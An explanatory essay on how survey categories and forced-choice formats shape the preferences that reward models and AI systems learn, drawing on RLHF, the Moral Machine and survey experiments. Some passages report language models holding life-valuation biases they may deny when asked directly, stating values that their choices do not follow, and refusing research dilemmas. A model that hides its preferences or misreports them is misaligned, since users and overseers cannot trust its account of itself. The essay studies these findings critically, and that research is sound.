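# How the Categories Used to Elicit Human Values Shape the Preferences AI Learns

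## How surveys and labels become preferences in an AI system

Value elicitation means asking people questions or collecting their choices to find out what they value. Economists use it to put a price on clean air. AI developers use it to train their systems. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour, and training makes the system produce more of the kind they picked. In every case, somebody has to describe the options before anyone can answer, and a description always leaves things out.

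A survey might ask whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare a man or a woman in the road when it can avoid only one of them. Gender is in the question because the survey's designer put it there, even though a respondent who answers "the woman" seems to show how much gender matters in deciding who lives. The designer could have given the pedestrians' ages instead, or their jobs, or which of them had crossed against the light. An attribute is a described feature of an option. A category scheme is the whole set of attributes, labels and answer options that a survey or labelling task gives people for describing things and responding. The scheme in this example has one attribute, gender, and two answers, "the man" and "the woman".

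It is also a forced choice. The respondent must pick one of the listed options and cannot declare a tie, refuse, or reply that the car should treat both people equally. Someone who finds it outrageous to rank pedestrians by gender still has to rank them. The Moral Machine, an online survey that posed dilemmas like this one to the public, had no "treat equally" answer. Some surveys soften the problem with a residual category, an "other" or "none of these" option for answers the scheme does not name. But the analyst learns little about why people chose it, because principled refusal and indifference are recorded the same way.

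### From a comparison to a score

The questions that AI developers ask have the same structure. An annotator, a person paid or recruited to label or compare texts for a dataset, reads two responses from a language model and marks the better one. The modern form of this method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which a system learned from people's choices between paired one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games.

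*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. About 40 contractors did the labelling. For each prompt, they ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. They also filled in a fixed form with a 1-to-7 scale for overall quality and yes-or-no entries for attributes such as hallucination, violent content, harmful advice and expressing a moral judgment, but there was no such entry for condescension or needless caution.

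The comparisons then go into a reward model, a model trained to predict which response people would prefer. It gives each response a single score, r, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If two options have equal scores, the predicted probability that people prefer option A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A's score is higher by 1, and to 0.88 if it is higher by 2. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer A. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

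The Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding five points to both scores changes no prediction, so a comparison cannot show that both responses were terrible. It also cannot show why the annotator chose as they did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the fitted scores do not determine how much a rater valued caution and how much concision. It fairly adds that the model was never a claim that human values are literally a single number. The model is an approximation, and problems arise when people treat it as a literal description of human values.

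In the last step, developers train the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The annotators influence this step indirectly, through the reward model's scores.

Preference training is now one of several methods developers use to train a language model after its initial reading of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, describes it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the result. Some newer reward models, covered in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), write a critique of a response before scoring it. Another technique, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons directly. Someone still has to decide what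 a good response is and which answers a judge may give, even when the judge is another AI model.

### One hundred people and the number they produce

Go back to the car, and suppose 100 people answer. Ninety of them want gender ignored. The other ten want women saved.

Under forced choice, the ninety have to pick someone. Suppose 54 pick the woman and 36 pick the man, perhaps out of a vague sense of courtesy or because of the order of the answers on the screen. With the ten who also chose the woman, the totals are 64 votes for her and 36 for the man. With only two options, the Bradley–Terry fit reproduces this tally exactly, so the learned difference in scores is ln(64/36) ≈ 0.58.

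If the survey adds an "equal" option, the ninety choose it. Christiano and colleagues included such an option, and their rule amounts to counting each "equally good" answer as half a vote for each side. The ninety therefore contribute 45 votes to each pedestrian, the ten bring the woman's total to 55, and the learned difference falls to ln(55/45) = 0.20.

That is an improvement, but nobody could tell from either number that 90 people wanted gender ignored. A different hundred people, of whom 55 would always save the woman and 45 would always save the man, would also produce 0.20. The reward model gets the same score difference from both groups, even though the original hundred nearly all agree that gender should not count and the second hundred are sharply split over whose life counts for more.

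The 2017 interface also let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers left those answers out of the data. A respondent who rejects ranking by gender might well choose that option. If all ninety do, the remaining data consist of ten votes for the woman and none for the man. The formula then has no finite solution, because a larger difference always fits the data better, and only the technical limits that engineers put on the fit stop the difference from growing. The same hundred people with the same convictions can therefore yield 0.58, 0.20 or an arbitrarily large number, depending on which answers the interface offers.

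Training can then enlarge the difference. Suppose the system starts with even odds between the two pedestrians, and the penalty for drifting has a weight of 0.1. The system's best odds are then the odds in the tally raised to the power of 1/0.1, or 10. For the forced-choice data this gives (64/36)^10, or about 315 to 1 in favour of the woman. For the data with an "equal" option it gives about 7 to 1. A system that ignored gender would have stayed at 1 to 1. The data show an apparent trade-off, meaning a willingness to give up one value for another that may depend on how the question was built. Most of the respondents here would reject that trade-off.

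This example is deliberately simple. A real reward model scores many thousands of varied texts, and if one of the responses had been "the car should not consider gender", the ninety could have preferred it. The formula loses their view because none of the options expressed it. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers on human feedback and found that most studies collecting comparisons gave annotators no way to answer that neither output was good, though some allowed ties. They thought this gap might matter most for judgments of harm, where both outputs may be bad.

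### What an answer is

How much damage a category scheme does depends on what the answers were in the first place, and researchers have held at least three views about what they were.

The simplest view is that an answer reports a preference the person already had. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) quotes a comparison with body temperature, in which the value already exists and people report it as best they can, perhaps with some bias. If that is right, a category scheme is a measuring instrument and can be wrong. The designer should find out which attributes people already use and include an answer for every common view. On this view, the ninety had an opinion that the survey didn't record, and adding an option fixes most of the problem.

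Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that this picture is often good enough. It works when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, held their views beforehand, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions. But labels can still mislead, because one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Each may answer consistently, so asking them twice would not reveal the difference. The remedy is a better label, since they are honestly answering different questions.

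In Slovic's view, people often construct a preference while answering, out of whatever the question makes salient. His evidence comes from asking for the same preference in two ways. In one experiment, 67% of people chose a highway safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. The experimenters inferred each person's preference from that value, and only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives. People choosing directly tend to go by the most important attribute, while filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money.

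The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit related experiments in which people chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. They controlled for incentives and question order, among other things, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So preference construction can be avoided, but those conditions are unusual, and people don't get market feedback on their opinions about whether gender should decide who lives.

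If preferences are constructed, no category scheme is neutral, because listing an attribute gives people a reason to use it. Slovic endorses the advice that survey designers see themselves as architects who help build preferences rather than archaeologists who uncover them. In practice, that means choosing attributes they can defend openly, asking the question in more than one form, and treating a result as specific to its form until other forms produce the same result.

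The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers have no attitude behind them. In his data, the same Americans answered the same policy questions about two years apart, and on a typical question only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times. Random answers would have produced about 10 in 20. As Ghafouri and colleagues explain the idea, people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. No choice of attributes can help when there is no attitude to describe. An easy "no opinion" option does help, along with repeated questions to identify people who should have chosen it.

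Converse's thesis has always been disputed. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply that used data from the same series of interviews, rejects the claim that only 20 to 30% of the public had true attitudes, partly because a person who has a true attitude can still give different answers over time. It is also unclear how far Converse's finding applies to AI preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues, who report unstable ratings in two AI datasets, concede that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than taking a position on abstract policy.

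One person can fit more than one of these accounts. The ninety have a settled view on whether gender should count, but quite possibly no view on which pedestrian to save, which is the only question in the forced choice. Their lean of 54 to 36 could be a constructed preference or noise (90 coin tosses give 54 or more heads about 4% of the time). For contested moral questions like this one, Slovic's account looks like the safest working assumption, because it requires the designer to test the categories, and little is lost if the preferences turn out to be stable.

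### Preferences standing in for values

Much research on aligning AI with human values relies on the first view without arguing for it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this view "preferentist" and breaks it into three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that matching an AI system to people's preferences will make it safe and aligned with their values.

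Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common such assumptions are. They started from four influential papers, including the 2017 and 2022 ones above, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and two readers assessed each of the remaining 94 against a fixed list of questions. By their count, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% did not identify a specific group whose values the system should follow.

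These figures are less reliable than they look. The readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, with a kappa of 0.22 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed more often on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, at about 86% with a kappa of 0.47. All four starting papers are about learning from human feedback, so the papers citing them were almost certain to include a high share of preference-based work. It seems safe to conclude that most papers do not define values, but not to rely on the exact figure of 79%.

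Leaving values undefined is sometimes a deliberate choice. Smart and colleagues quote the InstructGPT paper's statement that its procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. That claim is modest and accurate, but those preferences came from rankings and forms that somebody had designed, and a different form might have produced different preferences.

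## The Moral Machine and the missing option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine shows how much the available answers can change the result, because other researchers later asked its questions with one more answer option. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the website to the public in 2016. Each session had 13 scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed. Visitors saw two pictures of what could happen next and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one picture the car stayed on course and in the other it swerved, but somebody died either way.

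*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save, collected from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine attributes: whether the characters were humans or pets, their number, age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. In one example, the car can kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Someone who saves the passengers may want to protect the boy, may object to crossing against the signal, or may believe a car should protect the people inside it.

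One click can't show which attribute drove the choice, but the website mixed the attributes in many combinations, so a statistician with enough clicks can separate their effects. This method, called conjoint analysis, normally works with only a few attributes because the number of combinations grows so fast. The team had enough participants to study nine at once. They wanted the results to inform policy, reasoning that people would refuse to buy cars whose ethics they rejected.

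### What the age result means

The experiment's main statistic is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, it is the probability that respondents spared young characters minus the probability that they spared old ones, averaged over all the other attributes:

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}) = 0.49$$

When a scenario sets young people against old ones, sparing one group means killing the other, so the probabilities of sparing each group add up to 1. That makes them about 0.745 for the young and 0.255 for the old, so respondents spared the young roughly three times in four.

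*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine values. The largest is 0.58 for sparing humans over pets, followed by 0.51 for sparing more lives over fewer and 0.49 for sparing the young over the old. The value is 0.35 both for sparing people who cross legally and for sparing people of higher status. The remaining values are 0.16 for sparing the fit, 0.12 for sparing women, 0.10 for sparing pedestrians, and 0.06 for staying on course.

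The age figure has a standard error of 0.0008, so the same website with the same sort of visitors would almost certainly produce it again. But respondents had only two options, so collecting more responses would not show how people would have used a third. The figure of 0.49 also doesn't describe any particular person. It would be the same if 49% of respondents always spared the young and the other 51% tossed a coin.

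Rule 9 of Germany's 2017 ethics commission on automated driving prohibits any distinction between victims based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues wrote that this clearly clashed with the public's strong preference for sparing the young. They didn't tell policymakers to follow that preference, but warned of a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrificed a child. Their warning depends on people wanting cars to take age into account, but visitors to the Moral Machine who wanted cars to ignore age had no way to say so.

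### Adding a third answer

Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) soon criticized the experiment in a letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) directly tested the missing option to treat people equally.

Their first study was a split-form test, which randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to different versions of a question. One group had to choose between two ways to program cars, for example to kill elderly people and save children or the reverse. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally. Each question dealt with one attribute, whereas the Moral Machine had combined several in a scenario.

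When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose to save the women. In the group that could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so.

The second study, with 843 Americans, tested whether people liked the third answer only because it didn't mention killing. The new wording had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people again chose it, with 92.6% wanting gender ignored, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% still preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. That makes some sense, since jaywalking is something a person does and may help cause the accident.

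Three attributes can be compared across all the versions using the published figures. The Moral Machine column shows each AMCE converted into a share of decisions, as for age above.

| Comparison | Moral Machine: spared the first group | Bigman and Gray, forced: spared the first group | Study 1: chose equal treatment | Study 2: chose equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 56% | 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
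| Young or old | about 75% | 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More lives or fewer | about 76% | 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The last row suggests that respondents didn't choose equal treatment simply because it sounded nicest. If they had, they would also have chosen it when the groups differed in size, and most of them didn't. They wanted cars to save more lives and to disregard gender. The two-option question couldn't separate those opinions, because it produced large majorities for both "save more" and "save women".

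In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One decided using what Bigman and Gray call structural features, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status, and 89.9% rejected it. But this was also a forced choice. A respondent who wanted cars to spare children but ignore gender and status had no such car to choose, and would probably have picked the first one. So the result is good evidence that respondents opposed using all the personal features together, but poor evidence about whether they opposed using age alone.

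Bigman and Gray also ask what would have followed if the Moral Machine had included race and forced people to choose between killing black people and killing white people. The totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants to share the road with racist cars. They argue that the same logic applies to the features that the website did include. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, a 2019 paper, makes the related point that omitting race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice. If designers would refuse to act on any result for race, then they are using some standard other than people's responses to decide which results count, and they owe an explanation of why gender or status is different.

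### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), accepted that the way researchers measure preferences can affect the result, but they applied the same point to the first study, where the word "kill" appears in two of the answers but not the third. They suggest that the third answer could just as validly say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The second study's wording falls between these two versions, and it lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

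This is a good objection, but it is stronger for some attributes than for others. The age figure fell by 16 points, from 77.3% to 61.1%, while the gender figure fell by only 5 and stayed above 90%. Some of the drop may also come from asking different people, since the first study used samples that roughly matched the American and British populations and the second used volunteers from an online work platform.

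The reply's other main evidence came from a part of the Moral Machine that the team had not published. After the 13 scenarios, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could choose to treat them equally by leaving it in the middle. The slider used no loaded wording. The team had responses from 585,531 people, over 99% of whom had moved at least one slider.

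The sliders confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young, and people who cross legally. For four other attributes, including gender and fitness, the most common position was equal treatment, which Awad and colleagues take as confirmation that the original preferences were weak. Social status was the only attribute on which the scenarios and sliders clearly differed. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but chose equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the scenario choices revealed an implicit bias that people would not want cars to act on.

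Each slider started at the website's estimate of the visitor's preference, based on their clicks a few minutes earlier. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that people may have been reluctant to contradict those choices. That would matter most for strong preferences such as age, where the slider started furthest from the middle. But the status preference did not persist on the sliders, even though the same reluctance should have preserved it.

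The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. The sliders and the third answer both show support for equal treatment on gender, fitness and status, and for saving more lives. The main disagreement is about age. The status result is also a problem for anyone who wants to use AMCEs on their own. Status and lawfulness had the same AMCE, 0.35, but only the preference for the lawful remained when people could choose equality, and nothing in the AMCEs indicated that the two would differ.

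### Could respondents have ignored age?

The reply also contains an argument that, if it worked, would justify forced choice in general. Every scenario varied at least two attributes, so people who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided on some other basis. Awad and colleagues write that if millions of people had done so, the age preference would have disappeared and age would have ranked last.

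If every visitor believes age should not count and tosses a coin whenever nothing else separates the groups, they spare the young half the time and the AMCE is 0. The same happens if they instead always fall back on a rule such as staying on course, because the website varied the car's course independently of age. The claim is correct in both cases.

But people who have to pick someone may well pick the child. Suppose visitors decide half of the scenarios by other attributes. In the other half, they see no reason to prefer either group, but spare the young because they have to answer. The age effect would be 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, which averages to 0.50. Visitors who all wanted age ignored would then produce almost exactly the number that the experiment reported. Nobody knows how many visitors behaved like this, but we can't rule it out from the clicks alone.

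Bigman and Gray's results give some evidence of how people break such ties. They assigned people to the two versions at random, so about 97.9% of the forced group would presumably have chosen to treat men and women equally if they could. If those people had tossed coins, the vote would have been close to even, but 87.7% of the group saved the women. Even if the remaining 2.1% all did so, about 87% of the people who wanted equality must have chosen women too. The same calculation for age gives about 95%. Both splits are far more uneven than the 54-to-36 split in the previous section's 100-person example.

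Applying those percentages directly to the Moral Machine would be unfair. Bigman and Gray's question gave people only gender to base their decision on, while Moral Machine scenarios included other attributes, and people favored women in only 56% of those decisions. Adding attributes seems to weaken a preference without removing it.

A person who would rather the child lived, if someone has to die, does seem to have a real preference, even if it is slight. But the average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the same whether people hold that preference as a conviction or use it only to break a tie, and someone writing rules for cars needs to know which.

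### A car that ignores gender still has to hit someone

Neither team had explained what a car that treats people equally does. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) divide the idea into impartiality and a rule for choosing what to do. Impartiality, as they use the word, only requires that personal characteristics not influence the decision, so the car needs the second rule to make one. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between cases, and all of these are impartial.

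They gave 102 people three dilemmas, which involved choosing between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each dilemma came in three versions, each with a third answer that spelled out one of those rules. The wording no longer hid the deaths. For instance, the alternating option said that the car would sometimes kill the doctor and sometimes the homeless person.

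Respondents chose the impartial answer in 89.5% of gender cases, 73.5% of status cases and 41.2% of age cases. They also chose it more often when it meant inaction (76.1%) than when it meant random choice (67.0%) or alternation (61.1%). Earlier researchers had found that people like random choice in these dilemmas. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suspected that people liked its impartiality, and the preference for inaction fits that. But the design can't distinguish this from the possibility that some respondents cared little about impartiality and chose inaction because they would rather a car didn't swerve into anybody.

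On age, a majority of 58.8% now preferred to save the child, the opposite of what Bigman, one of the researchers, had reported in 2020. The paper suggests that the concrete wording explains the change, since the 2020 study had asked about equal treatment without saying what it meant. With 102 people, the 58.8% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so it would be rash to conclude that most people want cars to favour children. Opinion on age seems divided, with the majority depending on the wording. On gender, people consistently favoured equal treatment across three wordings of the third answer and a slider, and only the forced choice makes the public look as if it wants cars to prefer women.

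### From clicks to a decision rule

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used Moral Machine responses as training data before the Moral Machine team had published its main results. The paper drew on 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, about 14 each, to build a system that chooses among accident outcomes on society's behalf.

It works in four steps. First, people compare pairs of outcomes, each described as a list of features such as the number of victims and their age and gender. Second, the system learns a model of each voter that predicts their choice between any two outcomes, including ones they never saw. Third, it combines the individual models into one. Fourth, when the car faces a dilemma, the system uses the combined model to predict how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule to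 choose one. The researchers intended this only as a last resort, for cases that neither technical ways of avoiding the accident nor legal constraints could settle.

The model of preferences is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry formula. Each outcome's score, μ, is a weighted sum of its features, and a similar S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution Φ, turns the difference in scores into a probability:

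$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

Noothigattu and colleagues warn against reading these probabilities as ratios of worth. They write that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

They also prove that, under this model, the outcome with the highest score is an acceptable winner under all the common voting rules, so the car can compare scores instead of simulating an election. But this means that when two outcomes differ in only one respect, the size of the preference doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the learned weight for gender matched the Moral Machine's 56% for women. The difference in scores would be about 0.15, and in a dilemma where only gender differed, the car would kill the man every time, just as it would if the figure were 51%.

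The system can represent the opinion that cars should ignore gender only as a weight of exactly zero, which noisy data will hardly ever produce. The system needs a rule for ties, and the paper assumes an arbitrary one, such as alphabetical order, but in practice that rule would almost never apply.

### The Moral Machine as a test for language models

More recently, researchers have given the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models and compared their answers with people's. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on 10,000 generated scenarios that vary the same nine attributes. It computes an AMCE for each attribute and measures a model's alignment as the distance between its nine AMCEs and the human ones. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) evaluates robots that run on language models against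 the AMCEs of individual countries, rescaled so that the weakest national preference on each attribute becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1.

A yardstick like this penalises equal treatment. Take a model that follows German rule 9, so that its AMCEs for age, status, fitness and gender are all 0, and let it match the human values perfectly on everything else. With the raw global values, its distance from the human result is

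$$\sqrt{0.49^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.16^2 + 0.12^2} \approx 0.63$$

Now consider a second model that reproduces every human preference except that it is indifferent between killing a person and killing a pet. Its distance from the human AMCEs is 0.58, so by this measure it is better aligned than the first model. This distance is a reasonable way to check whether a model imitates the people who used the website. But calling it alignment with human values assumes that models should aim to match the answers people were forced to give.

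*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused to answer the dilemmas in initial testing, and attributes this to their built-in safety mechanisms. An AMCE does not capture these refusals, just as it did not capture human visitors' objections.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to look for values that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. They asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving a certain number of people from one country and saving a certain number from another. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a score much like a reward model's, and then fitted a curve for each country X as the number of lives N rises:

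$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The "exchange rate" between two countries is how many lives from one have the same total utility as one life from the other. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, researchers found that roughly 10 American lives had the same utility as 1 Japanese life. They described such results as deeply ingrained biases and added that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

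These ratios can exaggerate how strongly the model's choices favor one country over another. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp(gap/a), where the gap is the difference between their b values. With a slope of 1, a gap of 0.46 gives 1.6 lives to 1. With a slope of 0.2, the same gap gives 10 to 1. When the slope is small, the model's choices barely respond to how many people it saves, so a slight preference between countries can make it seem to value some people's lives far less than others'.

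In October 2025, Arctotherium ran a similar exercise on newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, this time with race and sex. The test is close to the experiment that Bigman and Gray had only imagined. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian on both. This is one blogger's test, and it has the same limitation as the original method.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) revisited the exchange rates by adding a neutral option, as Bigman and Gray had done for the Moral Machine. The paper asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives from 11 countries on two rating scales. The four-point scale forced the model to favour one country in each pair, and a hierarchy of countries appeared, as in the earlier work. The five-point scale had a midpoint for "no preference", and the model chose it for every pair. This was a clear reversal, although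 the paper averaged ratings instead of recomputing the exchange rates and ran this comparison on only one model.

Mazeika and colleagues partly address this by presenting each pair in both orders. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, its choices average out to 50%, and they count that as indifference, as with the coin toss. This works for a model that breaks ties by position, but one that breaks them by a slight lean towards one nationality will still appear to value those people's lives more.

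Conversely, an even split between two groups under forced choice is weak evidence that a model treats them alike. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and four other models on forced choices about which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. Adding a short cue, such as a line saying that people in a recent survey preferred saving one group, shifted the choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point from rerunning the test. In 44% of the cases where a model had split its choices evenly, a cue in favour of one group had a significantly different effect from the mirror-image cue in favour of the other.

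GPT-4o's "no preference" could reflect how the model would act, or it could be a polite answer it learned in training. The sliders raised the same question about people's answers on social status. The neutral answer is probably the better guide for a system that can decline to rank patients by nationality. If the system has to output a ranking, the lean it shows in forced choices will affect who comes first, even if it answers "no preference" when given that option.

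### When models may decline to choose

Allowing ties often, but not always, changes the results for language models substantially. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the values that 24 models state match their choices in concrete dilemmas. The models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. When they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. Allowing neutral answers only in these abstract comparisons improved the match, presumably because only firm preferences were left. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well pushed the correlation to zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained. A researcher could therefore report that a model's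 actions follow its values or that they don't, depending on which answers were permitted.

Sometimes a neutral answer is so popular that researchers remove it. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) describes an altruism study whose pilot offered a selfish, a balanced and an altruistic answer. All the models chose the balanced answer every time, so the researchers dropped it from the final version. That is understandable, because a question that every model answers the same way can't distinguish between them. But the unanimous choice was also the pilot's clearest finding, and the final scores don't reflect it.

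*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a paper on tests of social bias, reports a counter-example in which adding a neutral option rarely shifted models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points. Models used the option, but their definite answers followed much the same pattern as under forced choice. The paper also warns that how often a model abstains is weak evidence of how biased it is. These results fit what Blandfort and colleagues found, and suggest that a neutral option is more useful for providing extra information than for removing bias.

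Two studies of scarce medical treatment disagree about whether people or models choose the neutral option more often. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) let both flip a coin between two patients, and models did so much less often than people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found the opposite when one patient's own behaviour, such as heavy drinking, may have contributed to the illness. Most people gave the kidney to the other patient. The models agreed that the drinker was responsible for drinking but mostly chose random allocation. The studies used different models and different descriptions of the patients, so it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal. The models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* were also less willing to call the patient "at fault" for being denied the kidney than "responsible" for it, while people showed no comparable sensitivity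 to the wording.

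## Survey experiments on lists, omissions and splitting

Survey designers can add or leave out other answers besides a neutral one. Survey researchers and decision analysts have tested the effects by giving different groups the same question and changing which items the list named or how finely it divided them. Some experiments asked about values, such as what matters in a job, and others about beliefs, such as why cars fail to start.

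### Naming an item

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what the most important thing is for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of answers, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% of those who answered in their own words gave an answer that fit that category. The two versions of this question about values give very different impressions of how much people prize independence.

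Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports a milder case from a poll after the 2008 US presidential election, which asked voters what one issue had mattered most to them. One version of the question listed five issues and let people volunteer another, while the other version had no list. Of the voters who heard the list, 58% chose the economy and only 8% gave an answer that wasn't on it. Of those who heard no list, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer outside the five.

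*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, which asked people what they most wanted from a job. From a list of five answers, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. When the question was open, 21.3% gave an answer that coders classed as "stimulating work", and 1.8% mentioned promotion. Nearly 60% of the open answers fitted none of the five categories.

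Some of the gap may come from the coding. The coders kept "stimulating work" separate from satisfaction with the job (17.0%) and pleasant or enjoyable work (15.4%). Together the three make 53.7%, not far from the 59.1% who chose accomplishment. Perhaps many people meant roughly the same thing in both versions, and the coders divided it more finely than the list did. But that can't explain the result for advancement. Schuman and Presser also rebuilt the list from the open answers, as survey designers usually recommend. The new list still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted, and the two versions still gave different results.

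In 1987 Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested how misleading each kind of question could be. They asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country and gave one group a list of four rarely mentioned problems, including pollution and the quality of public schools. People in that group could also name a problem that wasn't on the list. About 60% of them picked one of the four, while only about 2% of people without a list mentioned any of them.

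In their second experiment, Schuman and Scott asked what the most important national or world event of the past 50 years was. About 1% of people mentioned the invention of the computer when they had no list, but about 30% chose it when it was on one. People answering the open question probably overlooked it because the word "event" made them think of wars and assassinations. They concluded that neither open questions nor lists reliably rank the public's choices.

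### What closed lists are good for

The computer result supports a common defence of closed lists, that people answering freely leave out things that seem too obvious to say or don't seem to be the kind of answer expected. Parents who care a great deal about independent thinking may still answer "a good education". Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-built closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. The wording of an open question also affects the answers. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) found in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities* that a new version of the "most important problem" question revealed more concern about global warming and the environment.

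In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) tested whether open answers reflect what respondents care about and found that, on balance, they do. He says closed questions came to dominate because open answers are harder and more expensive to code. Coding is less of an obstacle now that a language model can sort thousands of answers cheaply, but somebody still has to choose the categories.

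A list can distort the share of people who choose an answer and still show how that share changes. If a pollster asks the same question with the same list every year, the list inflates the share who name the economy each time, but a sudden rise probably means that people are more worried about it. Analysts who compare groups similarly assume that the list affects each group equally. Kalton and Schuman find this assumption often, but not always, reasonable. In the job experiment, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when respondents chose from the list, but not when they answered in their own words.

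This defence works better for pollsters than for AI developers, because pollsters can ignore the level and report the trend, whereas developers train reward models on the proportions themselves.

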